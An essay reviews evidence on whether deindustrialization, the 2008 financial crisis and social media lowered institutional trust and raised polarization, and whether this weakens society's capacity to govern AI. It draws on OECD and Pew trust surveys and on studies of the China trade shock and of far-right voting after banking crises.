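# Whether earlier economic and media shocks have weakened society's capacity to govern AI

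## The claim, its causal steps and today's levels of trust

Lawmakers began writing laws on artificial intelligence (AI) in the 2020s, when trust in government was low in many democracies and party politics in several of them had become more hostile. Scholars and commentators have blamed part of this distrust and hostility on three earlier disruptions: the loss of factory jobs, the 2008 financial crisis and the spread of social media. If they are right, those disruptions may also have made AI harder to govern, because a country whose citizens distrust its institutions, or whose parties cannot work together, may find it harder to write AI rules, enforce them and get companies and the public to accept them.

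The claim has three causal steps. First, a shock lowers trust in institutions or sharpens political division. Second, lower trust or sharper division makes a government less able to pass and apply rules. Third, the government therefore oversees AI less well. Each step could occur without leading to the next. A legislature may keep passing laws after people lose trust in it. If it becomes deadlocked, agencies may still have powers that cover much of what AI companies do.

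### Who has made the argument

*The Next Great Transformation*, an essay in The Ideas Letter, comes closest to making the whole argument in print. It borrows its framework from Karl Polanyi, who argued in 1944 that a society run by markets alone suffers so much dislocation that people turn to anyone who promises protection, including fascists and communists. According to the essay, globalization, technological change and immigration have already caused one such shock, AI will probably deepen it, and the resulting backlash will undermine the state's political capacity. However, the essay measures failure by lost geopolitical strength, and weak supervision of AI developers is at most a side effect.

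According to SuperSummary's study guide to *The Coming Wave*, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, argues that only nation-states can contain the new technologies, and that nation-states are fragile because resentment and inequality have fed distrust of government. This argument links distrust to AI oversight, but its first step is imprecise because resentment and inequality develop slowly and give researchers no start date to measure from. Saunders's essay *The United States Has Become a Low-Trust Society* is more specific about the early steps. It names the Iraq War, the 2008 crisis and COVID-19 among recent blows to trust and argues that Americans now govern differently as a result, but it is about American government in general, not AI in particular.

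Research on AI risk includes a related idea. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes disruptions that compound over time and wear down a society's resilience until some trigger causes collapse, but in its account AI itself causes the disruptions. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) draws lessons from social media about harms that build up through daily use. It makes an analogy between the two technologies, which is different from claiming that social media weakened the regulators of AI.

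*Blinded by the glare*, an essay from the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, asks why American government has done so little about large technology firms. It lists the depletion of social trust among the usual explanations but dismisses most of them as peripheral. It instead emphasises widespread addiction to devices and the sheer size of the firms, which could defeat even a well-trusted government. The five largest had combined revenue of about $1.68 trillion in 2024, roughly double the US defence budget.

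The full claim is therefore mostly an inference that combines research on economic shocks and political attitudes, research on trust and compliance, and the study of AI governance. The essays and books above argue for parts of it but do not estimate how much any shock has changed the quality of AI oversight. Even the middle step, from trust to compliance, is often assumed. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, regularly surveys trust. Its *Drivers of trust over time* (2026) opens with the proposition that trusted governments can find it easier to enact reforms without excessive enforcement. This is plausible, but it is the OECD's reason for running the survey, and the survey does not test it.

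### Terms

A *social shock* is a fast, large disruption to work, savings or public information that many people experience as a loss or a breach of expectations. One example is a plant closure that removes half a town's wages. Population ageing is too gradual to count. Social media fits the definition less well than a bank collapse, because it spread over years and many of its users welcomed it.

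*Institutional trust* is people's expectation that government, parliament, courts and agencies will act competently and fairly. Researchers usually measure it by survey. *Governing capacity* is the ability to pass rules, staff agencies that can apply them, and obtain compliance. *Legitimacy* is people's acceptance that an authority has the right to make a rule, even if they dislike the rule, as when a driver thinks a speed limit is absurd but accepts the council's right to set it.

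Polarization takes two forms that can change independently. *Ideological polarization* means that parties, politicians or voters are moving further apart on policy. *Affective polarization* is dislike and distrust of the other party's supporters, however much or little the two sides disagree on policy. Two parties might agree that companies should test AI models before release and still pass no law, because neither wants to give the other a success. A *populist* party or leader sets "the people" against an elite it calls corrupt and claims to be the only one who speaks for the people.

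*Social resilience* is a society's ability to absorb a disruption while its institutions keep working and keep public consent. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure something close to this for AI. It separates vulnerability (background conditions that predispose a society to harm) from coping capacity (the means to respond just after a shock) and adaptive capacity (policies that lower the risk over the longer term). It places state capacity under vulnerability and lists tax revenue as a share of GDP and the impartiality of public services as possible indicators. Its summary list includes no measure of public trust, which suggests that research on trust and research on societal capacity for AI are only loosely connected. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that AI might strengthen public administration, for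 example by cutting the cost of monitoring and compliance, so institutions that are weak when AI arrives need not stay weak.

Trust also differs from *trustworthiness*, which is how far an institution deserves trust. People who distrust a corrupt ministry have judged it correctly, and persuading them otherwise would leave them worse off. In the OECD survey, only 28% of respondents who named corruption among their country's top three problems had high or moderately high trust in the national government, and some of them presumably live under corrupt governments. The OECD regards such distrust as healthy up to a point, since it gives institutions a reason to improve. This complicates the claim, because if a government handles a crisis unfairly and trust falls, the shock may have exposed a weakness the institution already had. A trust survey alone cannot distinguish that case from one in which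 a sound institution lost trust it deserved.

### What the evidence can and cannot establish

The strength of the evidence depends on the kind of study. In a randomized experiment, researchers assign people by lot, for example to leave a social media platform for a month or to stay on it. This makes the two groups alike on average, so if their attitudes later differ by more than chance would produce, the difference comes from the assignment. But nobody can randomize a banking crisis, and a month's absence by a few thousand people reveals little about how society changed when nearly everyone joined. A natural experiment uses an event outside people's control to compare those more and less exposed to it. For example, researchers can compare towns whose factories happened to make the same goods as a new foreign competitor with towns whose factories did not. This lets them study real shocks over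 several years. They must assume that the towns would otherwise have changed in parallel, which they can check indirectly but cannot prove, and because they compare places, they miss any effect the shock had on the whole country at once. Survey correlations have the broadest coverage but provide the weakest evidence about causes. When people with money worries report less trust in government, the worry may have lowered their trust, a distrustful outlook may have made them worry, or poor health may have caused both.

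The claim concerns a *mediated effect*, one that runs through an intermediate step. In the simplest model, the size of such an effect is the product of its steps:

total effect = *a* × *b* × *c*

Here *a* is the loss of trust per unit of shock, *b* the loss of governing capacity per unit of lost trust, and *c* the loss of AI oversight per unit of lost capacity. In an invented example, each step is a moderate 0.3, with everything measured in standard deviations, a unit for how widely countries spread around the average. If the shock hits one country one standard deviation harder than another, the harder-hit country's AI oversight is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027 standard deviations weaker. That is less than a tenth of any single step, and a comparison of a few dozen countries would almost certainly fail to detect it.

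The uncertainty in each step also multiplies. If each of these invented values could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5, the total could be anywhere from 0.001 to 0.125. Someone who gives each of the three steps a 70% chance of being real, and treats them as independent, should give the whole chain about a 34% chance.

The model assumes a single causal path and effects proportional to their causes, and politics often violates both assumptions. A slight loss of support can change the outcome when a bill's passage depends on two votes. A financial crisis can cut an agency's budget directly, whether or not trust falls. Distrust may also raise public demand for regulation, which could cancel the total effect or even reverse it. So the multiplication does not prove that the effect is small, but strong evidence for the first step alone still leaves most of the question about AI open.

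### Levels of trust in 2025 and 2026

The latest OECD survey asked people in 33 member countries, mostly between September and November 2025, to rate their trust in the national government from 0 to 10. The OECD (2026) reported in June that, on average, 40% gave a score of 6 or more, which counts as high or moderately high trust, and 43% gave 4 or less. A majority gave 6 or more in only eight countries. People trusted the police, courts, local government and civil service more than the national government. This matters for AI because courts and civil servants do much of the enforcement.

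Average trust has changed little since 2021, despite talk of a crisis. In the 18 countries with comparable data from all three rounds of the survey, the average share of people who reported trust was 43.2% in 2021, 40.8% in 2023 and 42.7% in 2025. The 2021 figure may have been unusually high, since the pandemic seems to have raised trust in many countries. Changes within individual countries were much larger. Trust rose by 22 percentage points in Japan between 2021 and 2025, while in the Netherlands it fell between 2021 and 2023 and again between 2023 and 2025. Most countries used online samples with quotas, so a change of a point or two in the average deserves little weight.

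Averages also conceal wide differences between groups, which the OECD's *Socioeconomic conditions, political agency and trust* (2026) sets out.

| Basis of comparison | Share trusting the national government | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| Feels able to have a say in what government does, or does not | 69% and 22% | 47 |
| Voted for a governing party, or did not | 54% and 28% | 26 |
| Has no financial worries, or has them | 53% and 35% | 18 |
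| Has a post-secondary degree, or did not finish upper secondary school | 48% and 34% | 14 |

The trust gap by financial worry is what we would expect if economic shocks erode trust, and it persists when the OECD adjusts for the other characteristics. However, it is only a correlation, and it is smaller than the political gaps. In the countries with data for all three rounds, the education gap grew from 10 points in 2021 to 16 in 2025. Not all of that growth looks gradual. In the United Kingdom, less educated people were more trusting than more educated people by seven points in 2023, but less trusting by 31 points in 2025.

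The partisan gap in trust in the civil service also widened, from 10 to 15 points between 2021 and 2025. The whole change came from people who had not voted for the government, whose trust fell from 47% to 42%. This gap may be more worrying for governing capacity than the average level of trust, because a civil service has to apply every government's rules to supporters of every party.

The United States did not take part in the OECD survey. The Partnership for Public Service's *How trust in the U.S. government compares with democracies* reports a separate poll in which Americans answered the OECD's question in spring 2026. In that poll, 27% said they trusted the government, down from 33% in 2025 and 40% in 2022. That share would rank the United States 31st of 39 countries.

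The longest American series uses a stricter measure, the share of people who trust the government in Washington to do what is right "just about always" or "most of the time". That share was 17% in September 2025, according to Bell (2025) in *Public Trust in Government*, a Pew Research Center compilation. It was 77% in 1964, 36% in 1974 and about a quarter by 1980, a fall that Bell associates with the Vietnam War, the Watergate scandal and the economic troubles of the 1970s. The steepest loss therefore came well before the 2008 crisis and social media, and before the import competition that closed many American factories in the 2000s. Trust recovered in the mid-1980s, sank to 17% in one poll in June 1994, and reached a three-decade high after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Pew's smoothed trend fell from 41% in July 2004 to 24% in July 2007, again before the financial crisis reached its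 height. Trust has stayed at around 30% or lower since 2007, without the recovery that followed earlier falls. The shocks may have prevented a recovery, but the Iraq War or the bitterness of party politics may also have done so.

Much of the recent change in trust depends on which party holds the presidency. Between May 2024 and September 2025, as the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, trust fell from 35% to 9% among Democrats and rose from 11% to 26% among Republicans. AP-NORC (2026), a survey centre, found the same pattern in trust of information from federal agencies, which rose from 26% to 49% among Republicans over two years and fell from 72% to 41% among Democrats. Some of this is reflexive party loyalty, but some may be a fair judgment of agencies that changed under new leadership.

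Gallup's September 2026 poll found even lower trust. *Trust in Federal Government Sinks to New Depths* (Jones, 2026) reports record lows for all three branches of the federal government. *Americans are losing faith in their fellow voters* (Scribner, 2026) reports from the same poll that only 51% of adults trusted the American people as a whole to make democratic judgments, down from 86% in 1976. Local government still had the trust of 67%.

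Average trust across the OECD has been stable, which fits poorly with a continuous collapse. Even in the United States, some measures are low and flat. The July 2026 figures in *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* (Saad, 2026) put average confidence in national institutions below 30% for the fifth year running. The evidence better fits a version of the claim in which a shock pushes trust down to a new level and recovery takes many years. Greece is the OECD's main example. Trust in the Greek government averaged 44% before 2008, fell to 7% in 2012 and did not exceed 37% at its later peaks, although the economy and public administration have since improved. But the decline had begun in 2004, about five years before the depression.

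## Factory job losses and political division

China's share of world manufacturing exports rose from 4.8% in 2000 to 15.1% in 2010. Its sales to the United States grew fastest just after it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. American factories that made textiles, furniture and home electronics shrank or closed. Economists call this episode the China trade shock. It accounts for about a quarter of the fall in US manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007, or 1.5 to 2 million jobs, according to *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2025). That loss is modest relative to the whole US labour market, but it fell on a limited number of places at a known time, so researchers can treat it as a natural experiment and compare places by how exposed they were.

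### Measuring exposure to Chinese imports

Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *Importing Political Polarization?*, made this comparison for the United States. They measured exposure in commuting zones, which are groups of neighbouring counties that form one local labour market, and then matched the zones to congressional districts. The formula is:

exposure = sum over all industries of (industry's share of local employment × growth of Chinese import penetration in that industry)

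An industry's growth in import penetration is the rise in US imports of its goods from China, divided by the size of the US market for those goods in 1991. Market size is domestic shipments plus imports minus exports. The employment shares come from 2000, before most of the surge in imports, so an area's exposure does not depend on how it later adapted.

In an invented example, furniture imports from China rise by $6 billion in a market that was worth $40 billion, so import penetration grows by 15 percentage points. Machinery imports rise by $0.5 billion in a $50 billion market, so penetration there grows by 1 point. District A has 5% of its workers in furniture and 9% in machinery, while District B has 1.5% in furniture and 12.5% in machinery. No other industry in either district faces Chinese competition.

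- District A: 0.05 × 15 + 0.09 × 1 = 0.84
- District B: 0.015 × 15 + 0.125 × 1 = 0.35

Both districts have 14% of their workers in factories, but A is more than twice as exposed because it makes more of what China sells. Their exposure differs by 0.49, which is also the actual difference between congressional districts at the 75th and 25th percentiles.

A simple comparison of such districts could still mislead. If Americans start buying more furniture for reasons unrelated to China, imports and local factory jobs may rise together, and competition from China will look less harmful than it was. Autor and colleagues addressed this with an *instrument*, a second variable that tracks exposure but should be unrelated to American demand. They recalculated the formula using the growth of Chinese imports into eight other rich countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, and employment shares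 from ten years earlier. If Chinese furniture had become cheaper and better, Germans and Japanese would have bought more of it too. The researchers then used only the part of US exposure that the instrument predicts. This works as long as demand for the same goods did not jump in the United States and the other countries at once for a shared reason.

They also controlled for manufacturing's share of local employment, region, population make-up and earlier presidential votes. The comparison is therefore mostly between factory areas that made different products, rather than between factory towns and, say, university towns.

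### Results in the United States

The table shows how much more an area at the 75th percentile of exposure changed than one at the 25th. The t-statistic is the estimate divided by its standard error. Researchers usually treat a value of about 2 or more as unlikely to be due to chance.

| Outcome | Period | Extra change in the more exposed area | t-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News share of the cable news audience | 2004–2012 | +5.2 points | 2.0 |
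| Campaign money from liberal donors | 2002–2010 | +35% | 2.3 |
| Campaign money from moderate donors | 2002–2010 | +12% | 1.2 |
| Campaign money from conservative donors | 2002–2010 | +23% | 1.7 |
| Chance of electing a Republican to the House | 2002–2010 | +11.8 points | 2.0 |
| Chance of electing a conservative Republican | 2002–2016 | +13.2 points | 1.7 |
| Republican share of the presidential vote | 2000–2016 | +1.0 point | 1.9 |

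Households in exposed areas switched from MSNBC and CNN to Fox News, which leans right, without watching more cable news in total. Autor and colleagues call this a rightward shift rather than polarization because they found no group that moved left. Campaign donations did polarize, growing at both ends of the spectrum with no clear growth in the middle. By 2016, the gap in liberal donations had widened to 55%. The researchers say they have no preferred explanation for why viewing shifted right while donations polarized.

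Moderates, above all moderate Democrats, became less likely to win seats in Congress. By 2016 their reduced chance of winning equaled 86% of the conservative Republicans' gain, although the estimate for moderate Democrats alone is imprecise. Republicans won more seats in exposed districts without winning a larger share of the vote overall, probably because they gained votes in competitive districts and lost some in districts that were already safe for one party. Turnout rose by an extra 2.6 points, so these voters had not withdrawn from politics.

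The direction of the change depended on the area's racial and ethnic makeup. Exposure helped conservative Republicans in counties where most adults were non-Hispanic white. In counties where they were a minority, it raised a liberal Democrat's chance of winning by 21.5 points by 2016, and almost all of that gain came from moderate Democrats. White-majority counties dominate far more districts, so the Republicans gained overall. Autor and colleagues warn that splitting the data this way raises the risk of a false positive.

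The effect on presidential voting is small, but it can decide a close election. The same researchers calculated in a related note that if the trade shock had been half as large, Pennsylvania, Wisconsin and Michigan would have voted for Hillary Clinton in 2016 and made her president. They describe the scenario as restrictive because it changes nothing else about the election.

They call the evidence of an ideological realignment "strong though not definitive", which seems right. Several of the t-statistics fall just short of 2, and no single row of the table would persuade a sceptic. The case is stronger because three separate sources of data (television meters, donation records and election returns) all show the centre losing ground or the right gaining it.

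There is less evidence that the shock changed lawmaking. Autor and colleagues cite work by James Feigenbaum and Andrew Hall, who followed legislators from exposed districts through the Congress elected in 2008. These legislators became more likely to support protectionist trade bills, but their votes on other bills did not change systematically. The replacement of moderates began in the 2010 election, so any broader effect on legislation would have had to come after the period Feigenbaum and Hall studied.

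### Imports and votes in Western Europe

Western Europe faced competition from the same Chinese factories but has different party systems. In *The Trade Origins of Economic Nationalism*, Colantone and Stanig (2017) studied 76 elections in 15 countries between 1988 and 2007. Over that period, China's share of these countries' manufacturing imports rose from about 1% to 7%. They measured each region's exposure as the growth in Chinese imports per worker in the two years before each election, weighted by the region's earlier mix of industries. They used Chinese exports to the United States as an instrument for this exposure.

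A region at the 75th percentile of import exposure received about €50 more in new imports per worker than one at the 25th. This difference added about 0.7 percentage points to the vote for radical-right parties, or about a seventh of their average 5% share. Exposed regions also moved towards parties with more nationalist and more right-wing manifestos. The sample ends in 2007, so the financial crisis and the austerity that followed cannot explain the result.

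Service workers and public employees in exposed regions shifted about as much as factory workers did, although Chinese imports did not directly threaten their jobs. Colantone and Stanig conclude that people voted in response to their region's condition as well as their own losses. Hays, Lim and Spoon argue similarly, citing earlier research that found greater support for right-wing populism in trade-exposed regions, but no greater support among individuals harmed by globalization than among others. If so, a plant closure may change the politics of many more people than it puts out of work, and a survey that compares laid-off workers with their neighbours would miss most of the effect.

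The British referendum on leaving the European Union fits the pattern. Colantone and Stanig (2018), in *Global Competition and Brexit*, found more support for Leave in regions that Chinese imports had hit harder. According to their VoxEU summary, *Globalisation and Brexit*, an increase of one standard deviation in the import shock raised the Leave vote by two percentage points, in a referendum that Leave won by less than four. The number of immigrants in a region, and the number arriving, had no such association with the Leave vote. Attitudes to immigration did, but in an earlier version of the study, Colantone and Stanig (2016) showed that these attitudes followed the import shock more closely than they followed actual immigration.

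### Robots, layoffs and race

Factories need fewer workers because of robots as well as imports. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) studied the political effects of robots in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*. They estimated which occupations each person would probably have held before automation, given their age, education and region. They did not rely on current jobs because someone whom a robot had already displaced might now work in a shop. They combined these estimates with scores for how easily robots could do each occupation and with the pace at which the person's country was installing robots. People with higher exposure were more likely to support the radical right, even after the researchers controlled for hostility to immigrants, fear of losing status, cultural traditionalism and globalization.

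Baccini and Weymouth (2021), in *Gone For Good*, studied manufacturing layoffs from any cause across three US presidential elections. White voters were more likely to vote for Republican challengers in places with more layoffs. Baccini and Weymouth argue that factory closures threaten the dominant group's status as well as its income, so some white voters turn to candidates who they think will defend both. They expected voters of colour to respond differently to the same layoffs, which is consistent with the split between white-majority and other counties in the trade study.

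Local conditions other than race also matter. Some white, deindustrialized towns in the Midwest did not turn right, and Ternullo (2024), in *What We Get Wrong About White Workers*, attributes this to their long traditions of labour militancy. Her account is based on particular towns and is weaker statistical evidence than the studies above, but it suggests that local organizations can change how people interpret a job loss and whom they blame for it.

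### Votes are not trust

Most of this research measures votes, donations or viewing habits. Baccini and Weymouth study votes, and the Brexit research also covers attitudes to immigration. None of the research, including Autor and colleagues' 2020 study and the studies of European elections, has a survey measure of institutional trust.

Votes are a poor measure of trust. A laid-off worker may switch from a moderate to a radical candidate because she distrusts the whole political system, or because she believes the radical's promise of tariffs. If her candidate wins, her trust in government may even rise, since in the OECD's survey people who voted for a governing party report much more trust than others do.

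Two studies come closer. In an earlier working paper, Anelli and the same two co-authors found that greater exposure to robots lowered people's satisfaction with the government and with democracy, and their sense that they could influence politics. That last finding is notable because, in the OECD's comparison, feeling without a say goes with a larger gap in trust than any other characteristic. But satisfaction is not the same as trust. Someone can be dissatisfied with this year's policies and still expect the tax office to treat her fairly.

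The other study, *The Economic Determinants of the "Cultural Backlash"* (Colantone and Stanig, 2018), uses surveys from 15 Western European countries. People in regions with a larger import shock were less supportive of democracy and more favourable to a strong leader unconstrained by parliament and elections. The effect is small. An increase of one standard deviation in the shock lowers an index of democratic support by about 0.17 points, on a scale that spans six points. The import shock had no detectable effect on views about child-rearing, abortion or criminal punishment, so the discontent in exposed regions was specifically political rather than part of a general shift towards authoritarian views.

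Support for a strong leader and trust in a regulator could have quite different consequences for AI governance. A voter who wants fewer constraints on the executive might welcome strict rules for technology companies if the leader proposed them. The research on factory jobs provides good evidence that the shock increased ideological polarization, some evidence that it lowered satisfaction with democracy, and very little direct evidence about confidence in the agencies that apply rules. It does not test for effects on affective polarization.

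### Objections and replies

#### The statistics may overstate the certainty

The exposure formula gives similar scores to areas with similar industries. Two distant furniture towns, for example, will have similar scores and will also share anything else that affects furniture making, such as a new machine or a change in fashion. Autor and colleagues divided the country into 3,772 areas, each the overlap of a county and a congressional district, but these provide far fewer than 3,772 independent comparisons. The researchers allowed for links between areas in the same commuting zone or congressional district, but not between distant towns with the same industry. The true uncertainty is therefore probably larger than the t-statistics imply, and some results with t-statistics close to 2 might not survive a stricter test.

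Exposed areas might also have been moving right already. The controls for region, population and past votes reduce this worry, as does the timing of the Fox News result, since four-fifths of the long-run effect had appeared by November 2008. The timing of the congressional result is harder to explain, because exposure had almost no effect on Republican victories until 2010, when the import surge was largely over and the country was coming out of a financial crisis. Exposure to trade may have changed how districts reacted to the crisis, in which case the effect attributed to trade came from both shocks together.

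In Europe, Colantone and Stanig checked for existing trends by allowing them to differ according to each region's earlier mix of jobs, workers' skills and share of foreign-born residents. The estimated effect on the radical-right vote ranged from about 0.5 to 1.0 points, depending on the characteristic used, compared with 0.7 in the main estimate. These results suggest that trends linked to those characteristics do not explain the effect, but they cannot rule out a trend that nobody measured.

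A rival American study by Yi Che and co-authors found that Democrats gained votes in counties more exposed to Chinese competition, and that Republican presidential candidates seemed to lose votes there. Autor and colleagues reply that the Democratic gains are compatible with their own findings, because Republicans won more seats without winning more votes. On presidential elections, they point out that the rival study covers an earlier period, 1992 to 2008, and combines elections with and without a sitting president running. These replies are reasonable, but the disagreement shows that the presidential result depends on the years and methods chosen.

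#### Culture may matter more than economics

Some scholars, notably the political scientist Diana Mutz, think that voters turned to nationalist parties because of immigration, changing values and fear of losing status, and that job losses had little effect. Their studies typically put economic hardship and cultural attitudes into the same statistical model of voting. The attitudes predict the vote, hardship adds little to the prediction, and the researchers conclude that hardship does not matter.

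Colantone and Stanig object that such a model removes the effect it is meant to measure. Suppose a factory closes, and a resident becomes more hostile to immigrants as a result and therefore votes for the radical right. If a researcher compares her only with people who are equally hostile, the closure will appear irrelevant, even though it affected her vote by making her more hostile. In support, Colantone and Stanig show that the import shock made people more likely to see immigrants as a threat to national culture, though it did not clearly change their view of what immigrants do to the economy.

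The argument shows that economics matters, but not that it is the main cause. Colantone and Stanig accept that attitudes also have non-economic sources. The American results by race suggest that the economic shock moves voters away from the centre and group identity influences which way they go. Autor and colleagues consider several possible reasons for this. People may compete along racial lines for shrinking public funds, hardship may strengthen their attachment to their own group, or politicians may exploit divisive issues to bring out their supporters. The researchers say they cannot definitively distinguish between the first two.

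#### Polarization grew without factories too

American politics became more divided almost everywhere, including in places that never had a textile mill. The gap between the parties in Congress has been widening since the late 1970s. Autor and colleagues measure each legislator's ideology by who donates to them. By this measure, the average Republican and the average Democrat moved apart by 0.24 points between 1992 and 2002, and by another 0.12 between 2002 and 2016. Two-thirds of the widening between 1992 and 2016 therefore happened before the period in which the researchers study the effects of Chinese imports.

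They do not dispute this, and write that it would be unwarranted to call the trade shock the original or fundamental cause of polarization. Their method, like any comparison between places, also misses nationwide changes. A partial reply is that a local shock can have national effects through Congress. If exposed districts replace moderates with hardliners, the resulting Congress makes laws for every other district too.

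*Populism in Place*, by Broz, Frieden and Weymouth, traces the loss of industrial jobs and wages to trade, offshoring and automation since at least the 1970s. On this account, Chinese imports are only the latest part of a longer decline, and the economic explanation reaches back to the years when polarization began. But a fifty-year decline is not a sudden shock, and it overlaps with almost every other social change of the period, which makes its effects hard to separate from theirs.

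### How long the damage lasted, and whether compensation helped

Economists expected displaced workers to find other jobs or move away within a few years. In their 2025 update, which follows workers and places through 2019, Autor and colleagues found different results for places and for people. By 2013, exposed areas had added enough jobs in other sectors to replace the manufacturing jobs they had lost, and from then on employment grew faster there than elsewhere. However, the new jobs were mostly in lower-paid services such as shops, restaurants and health care, and the share of residents in work remained depressed because the population had grown faster than employment.

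Former factory workers mostly did not share in the recovery. Few moved into other sectors, and they became less likely to leave the area than similar workers elsewhere. Their earnings were still depressed in 2019, almost two decades after the shock began, although those formerly in the top third of earners had largely caught up. The new jobs went mainly to young people, women, US-born Hispanics and immigrants. Autor and colleagues suggest that this pattern could itself produce divisive politics, because older white workers saw their prospects stagnate while the population around them changed. This reading of the employment data is plausible, but they did not test it against voting data. If it is right, a recovery in local job numbers would not be enough to end the political effect.

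It is much less clear whether compensation softened the effect. In the United States, trade adjustment assistance offers retraining and income support to workers who lose their jobs to imports. The political scientist Yotam Margalit reported in 2011 that trade-related layoffs reduced the sitting president's vote in 2004, but by less in areas where the government had approved more of the affected workers for this help. This is encouraging, but it concerns votes against one president, not polarization or trust. Exposed areas also drew more heavily on government benefits in general, yet still moved away from the centre. The benefits may have been too small, or the shift might have been larger without them.

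Colantone and Stanig's explanation centres on compensation. They argue that Western governments won support for open trade after the Second World War by promising to protect those who lost from it. Once capital could move easily to low-tax countries, that promise became harder to fund, and voters who no longer believed it turned to parties that offered protection from imports. Colantone and Stanig cite earlier studies in which generous welfare provision raised support for open trade among exposed groups. However, their own estimates compare regions within the same country and year, so they do not show whether the same import shock had less effect in countries with more generous welfare. The 2025 update says only that aid to distressed places "may plausibly temper" polarization.

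Job losses from automation could be easier to compensate for than those from imports. In comments published by Bocconi University, Colantone says import competition led to the decline of entire industrial districts, whereas firms that adopt robots tend to be successful and produce income that a government could redistribute if it chose to.

The tariffs of 2018 and 2019 show that a policy can win over affected voters without repairing the economic damage. They failed to produce the manufacturing jobs that Donald Trump's first administration had promised, and they raised consumer prices. Even so, Autor and colleagues report in the 2025 update that voters in places the tariffs protected became less likely to identify as Democrats and more likely to support Trump in 2020.

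## Financial crises, austerity and trust in government

A banking crisis can hit a whole country within months, so researchers have compared countries over long periods as well as places within them. *Going to Extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2015) matches the results of 827 parliamentary elections in 20 advanced economies between 1870 and 2014 to 103 systemic banking crises. In these crises, bank runs, defaults and heavy losses led to public intervention, bankruptcies or forced mergers.

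### Elections after banking crises since 1870

Far-right parties won about 6% of the vote on average in the five years before a crisis and about 10% in the five years after. The far left made no comparable gain. These figures start in 1919 because the researchers found too little information to classify earlier parties. The far-right category includes both fascist and newer right-wing populist parties, and the populist parties account for most of the gains since the Second World War.

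Banking crises usually come with recessions, and a recession might push voters to the extremes without any bank failing. To separate the two, Funke and colleagues located each peak in national income per person and called the decline from there to the next low point a recession. They classed a recession as financial if a banking crisis began within a two-year window around the peak, and as normal otherwise. They then estimated this equation separately for each of the five years after the peak:

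change in a political measure since the peak = country average + *F* (if the recession was financial) + *N* (if it was normal) + adjustment for growth and inflation

If *F* is much larger than *N*, the bank failures matter as well as the recession. But financial recessions also tend to be deeper, so the researchers ran a stricter comparison using only the worst non-financial recessions, in which income per person fell faster than in the average financial recession.

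The table gives the results as approximate percentage changes. At the usual 5% threshold, only the figures for financial recessions differ from zero.

| Outcome | Financial recession | Normal recession | Deep non-financial recession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far-right vote after five years, 1919–2014 | +33 | +8 | +12 |
| Far-right vote after five years, 1950–2014 | +36 | +9 | +29 |
| Governing parties' vote after two years, 1950–2014 | −9 | 0 | 0 |
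| Street protests after four years, 1950–2014 | +29 | 0 | +4 |

Funke and colleagues summarize the far-right gain after a financial crisis as about 30%, which would take a party from 6% of the vote to about 8%. The contrast with normal recessions is clear, but the contrast with deep non-financial recessions is less certain. Two years into a postwar financial recession, the far right had gained about 23%, compared with nothing in deep non-financial recessions, and a gap that large would rarely arise by chance. By the fifth year, however, the estimate for deep non-financial recessions was nearly as high as the one for financial recessions, and it is so imprecise that the true figure could be well below zero or twice the financial estimate.

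The interwar evidence is also mixed. Other recessions helped the far right in those years too, and part of the interwar rise comes from Germany and Italy alone. But the overall result holds when the researchers leave out both the Great Depression and the 2008 crisis. The measure also depends on party labels, so it would miss a shift to the right inside an established party, such as the one the trade studies found among American Republicans.

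Governments also became weaker. In the five years after a postwar crisis, governing parties' share of the vote was about 4.4 percentage points below its usual level, and parliament contained about one extra party. Funke and colleagues measure fragmentation as the probability that two randomly chosen members of parliament belong to different parties. For example, in a 100-seat parliament split evenly between two parties, that probability is 0.51. If one party splits into groups of 30 and 20, it rises to 0.63. The average increase after a postwar crisis was about 0.06, half the increase in this example. Before the Second World War, crises had no clear effect on any of these measures.

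These changes could reduce governing capacity without any loss of trust, since a coalition short of a majority struggles to pass bills. In the years after postwar crises, governments with smaller vote shares faced more episodes that threatened to bring them down. This is only a correlation, and it concerns whether governments survived, not how many laws they passed. Several legislatures did adopt strict new financial rules after 2008.

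### Bailouts and blame

Funke and colleagues suggest several reasons why voters might react more strongly to a banking crash than to other recessions. People may see an oil shock or a war as bad luck, but blame a crash on policy failure and favouritism. Governments also tend to rescue banks with public money, which is very unpopular. A crash may also cause uglier disputes between creditors and debtors, or a larger rise in inequality. The researchers did not test any of these explanations.

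Danatbank, one of Germany's largest banks, failed in July 1931 during the country's banking crisis. *Financial Crises and Political Radicalization* (Doerr, Gissler and colleagues, 2022) compares towns and cities where the bank had a presence with those where it had none. Incomes fell further in places where the bank had a presence, and the Nazi vote there rose by up to 2.9 percentage points more between September 1930 and July 1932, on top of an average gain of about 17 points. The two groups had voted alike in every earlier federal election, including the one held in 1930 during the Depression, so it is less likely that the places with Danatbank were already moving towards the Nazis.

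Dresdner Bank also failed and did similar economic damage to the places that depended on it, but its failure did not produce the same surge in Nazi votes. Newspapers had singled out Danatbank and its manager, Jakob Goldschmidt, while Nazi propaganda presented the crisis as proof that Jews controlled finance. In places with a history of antisemitism, Danatbank's presence added about 6 points to the Nazi gain. The political effect of economic loss therefore depended on whom people blamed and on prejudices they already held, much as the effect of Chinese imports in the United States varied with an area's racial make-up.

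### How long the effects lasted

If the 2008 crisis followed the historical pattern, it should have stopped affecting elections before legislators turned to AI. *Going to Extremes* finds that the far-right gain peaks around the fifth year after a crisis begins, then shrinks, and is no longer distinguishable from zero after the eighth year. By the tenth year, most measures are back near their starting point. The number of parties in parliament takes longest to return to normal.

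A decade after the 2008 crash, the three researchers revisited the question in Foreign Affairs' *The Financial Crisis Is Still Empowering Far-Right Populists*. They wrote that voting patterns had usually returned to normal five years after a financial crisis, which is somewhat faster than their own estimates imply, but that this time parliaments were still fragmented and far-right parties were still strong.

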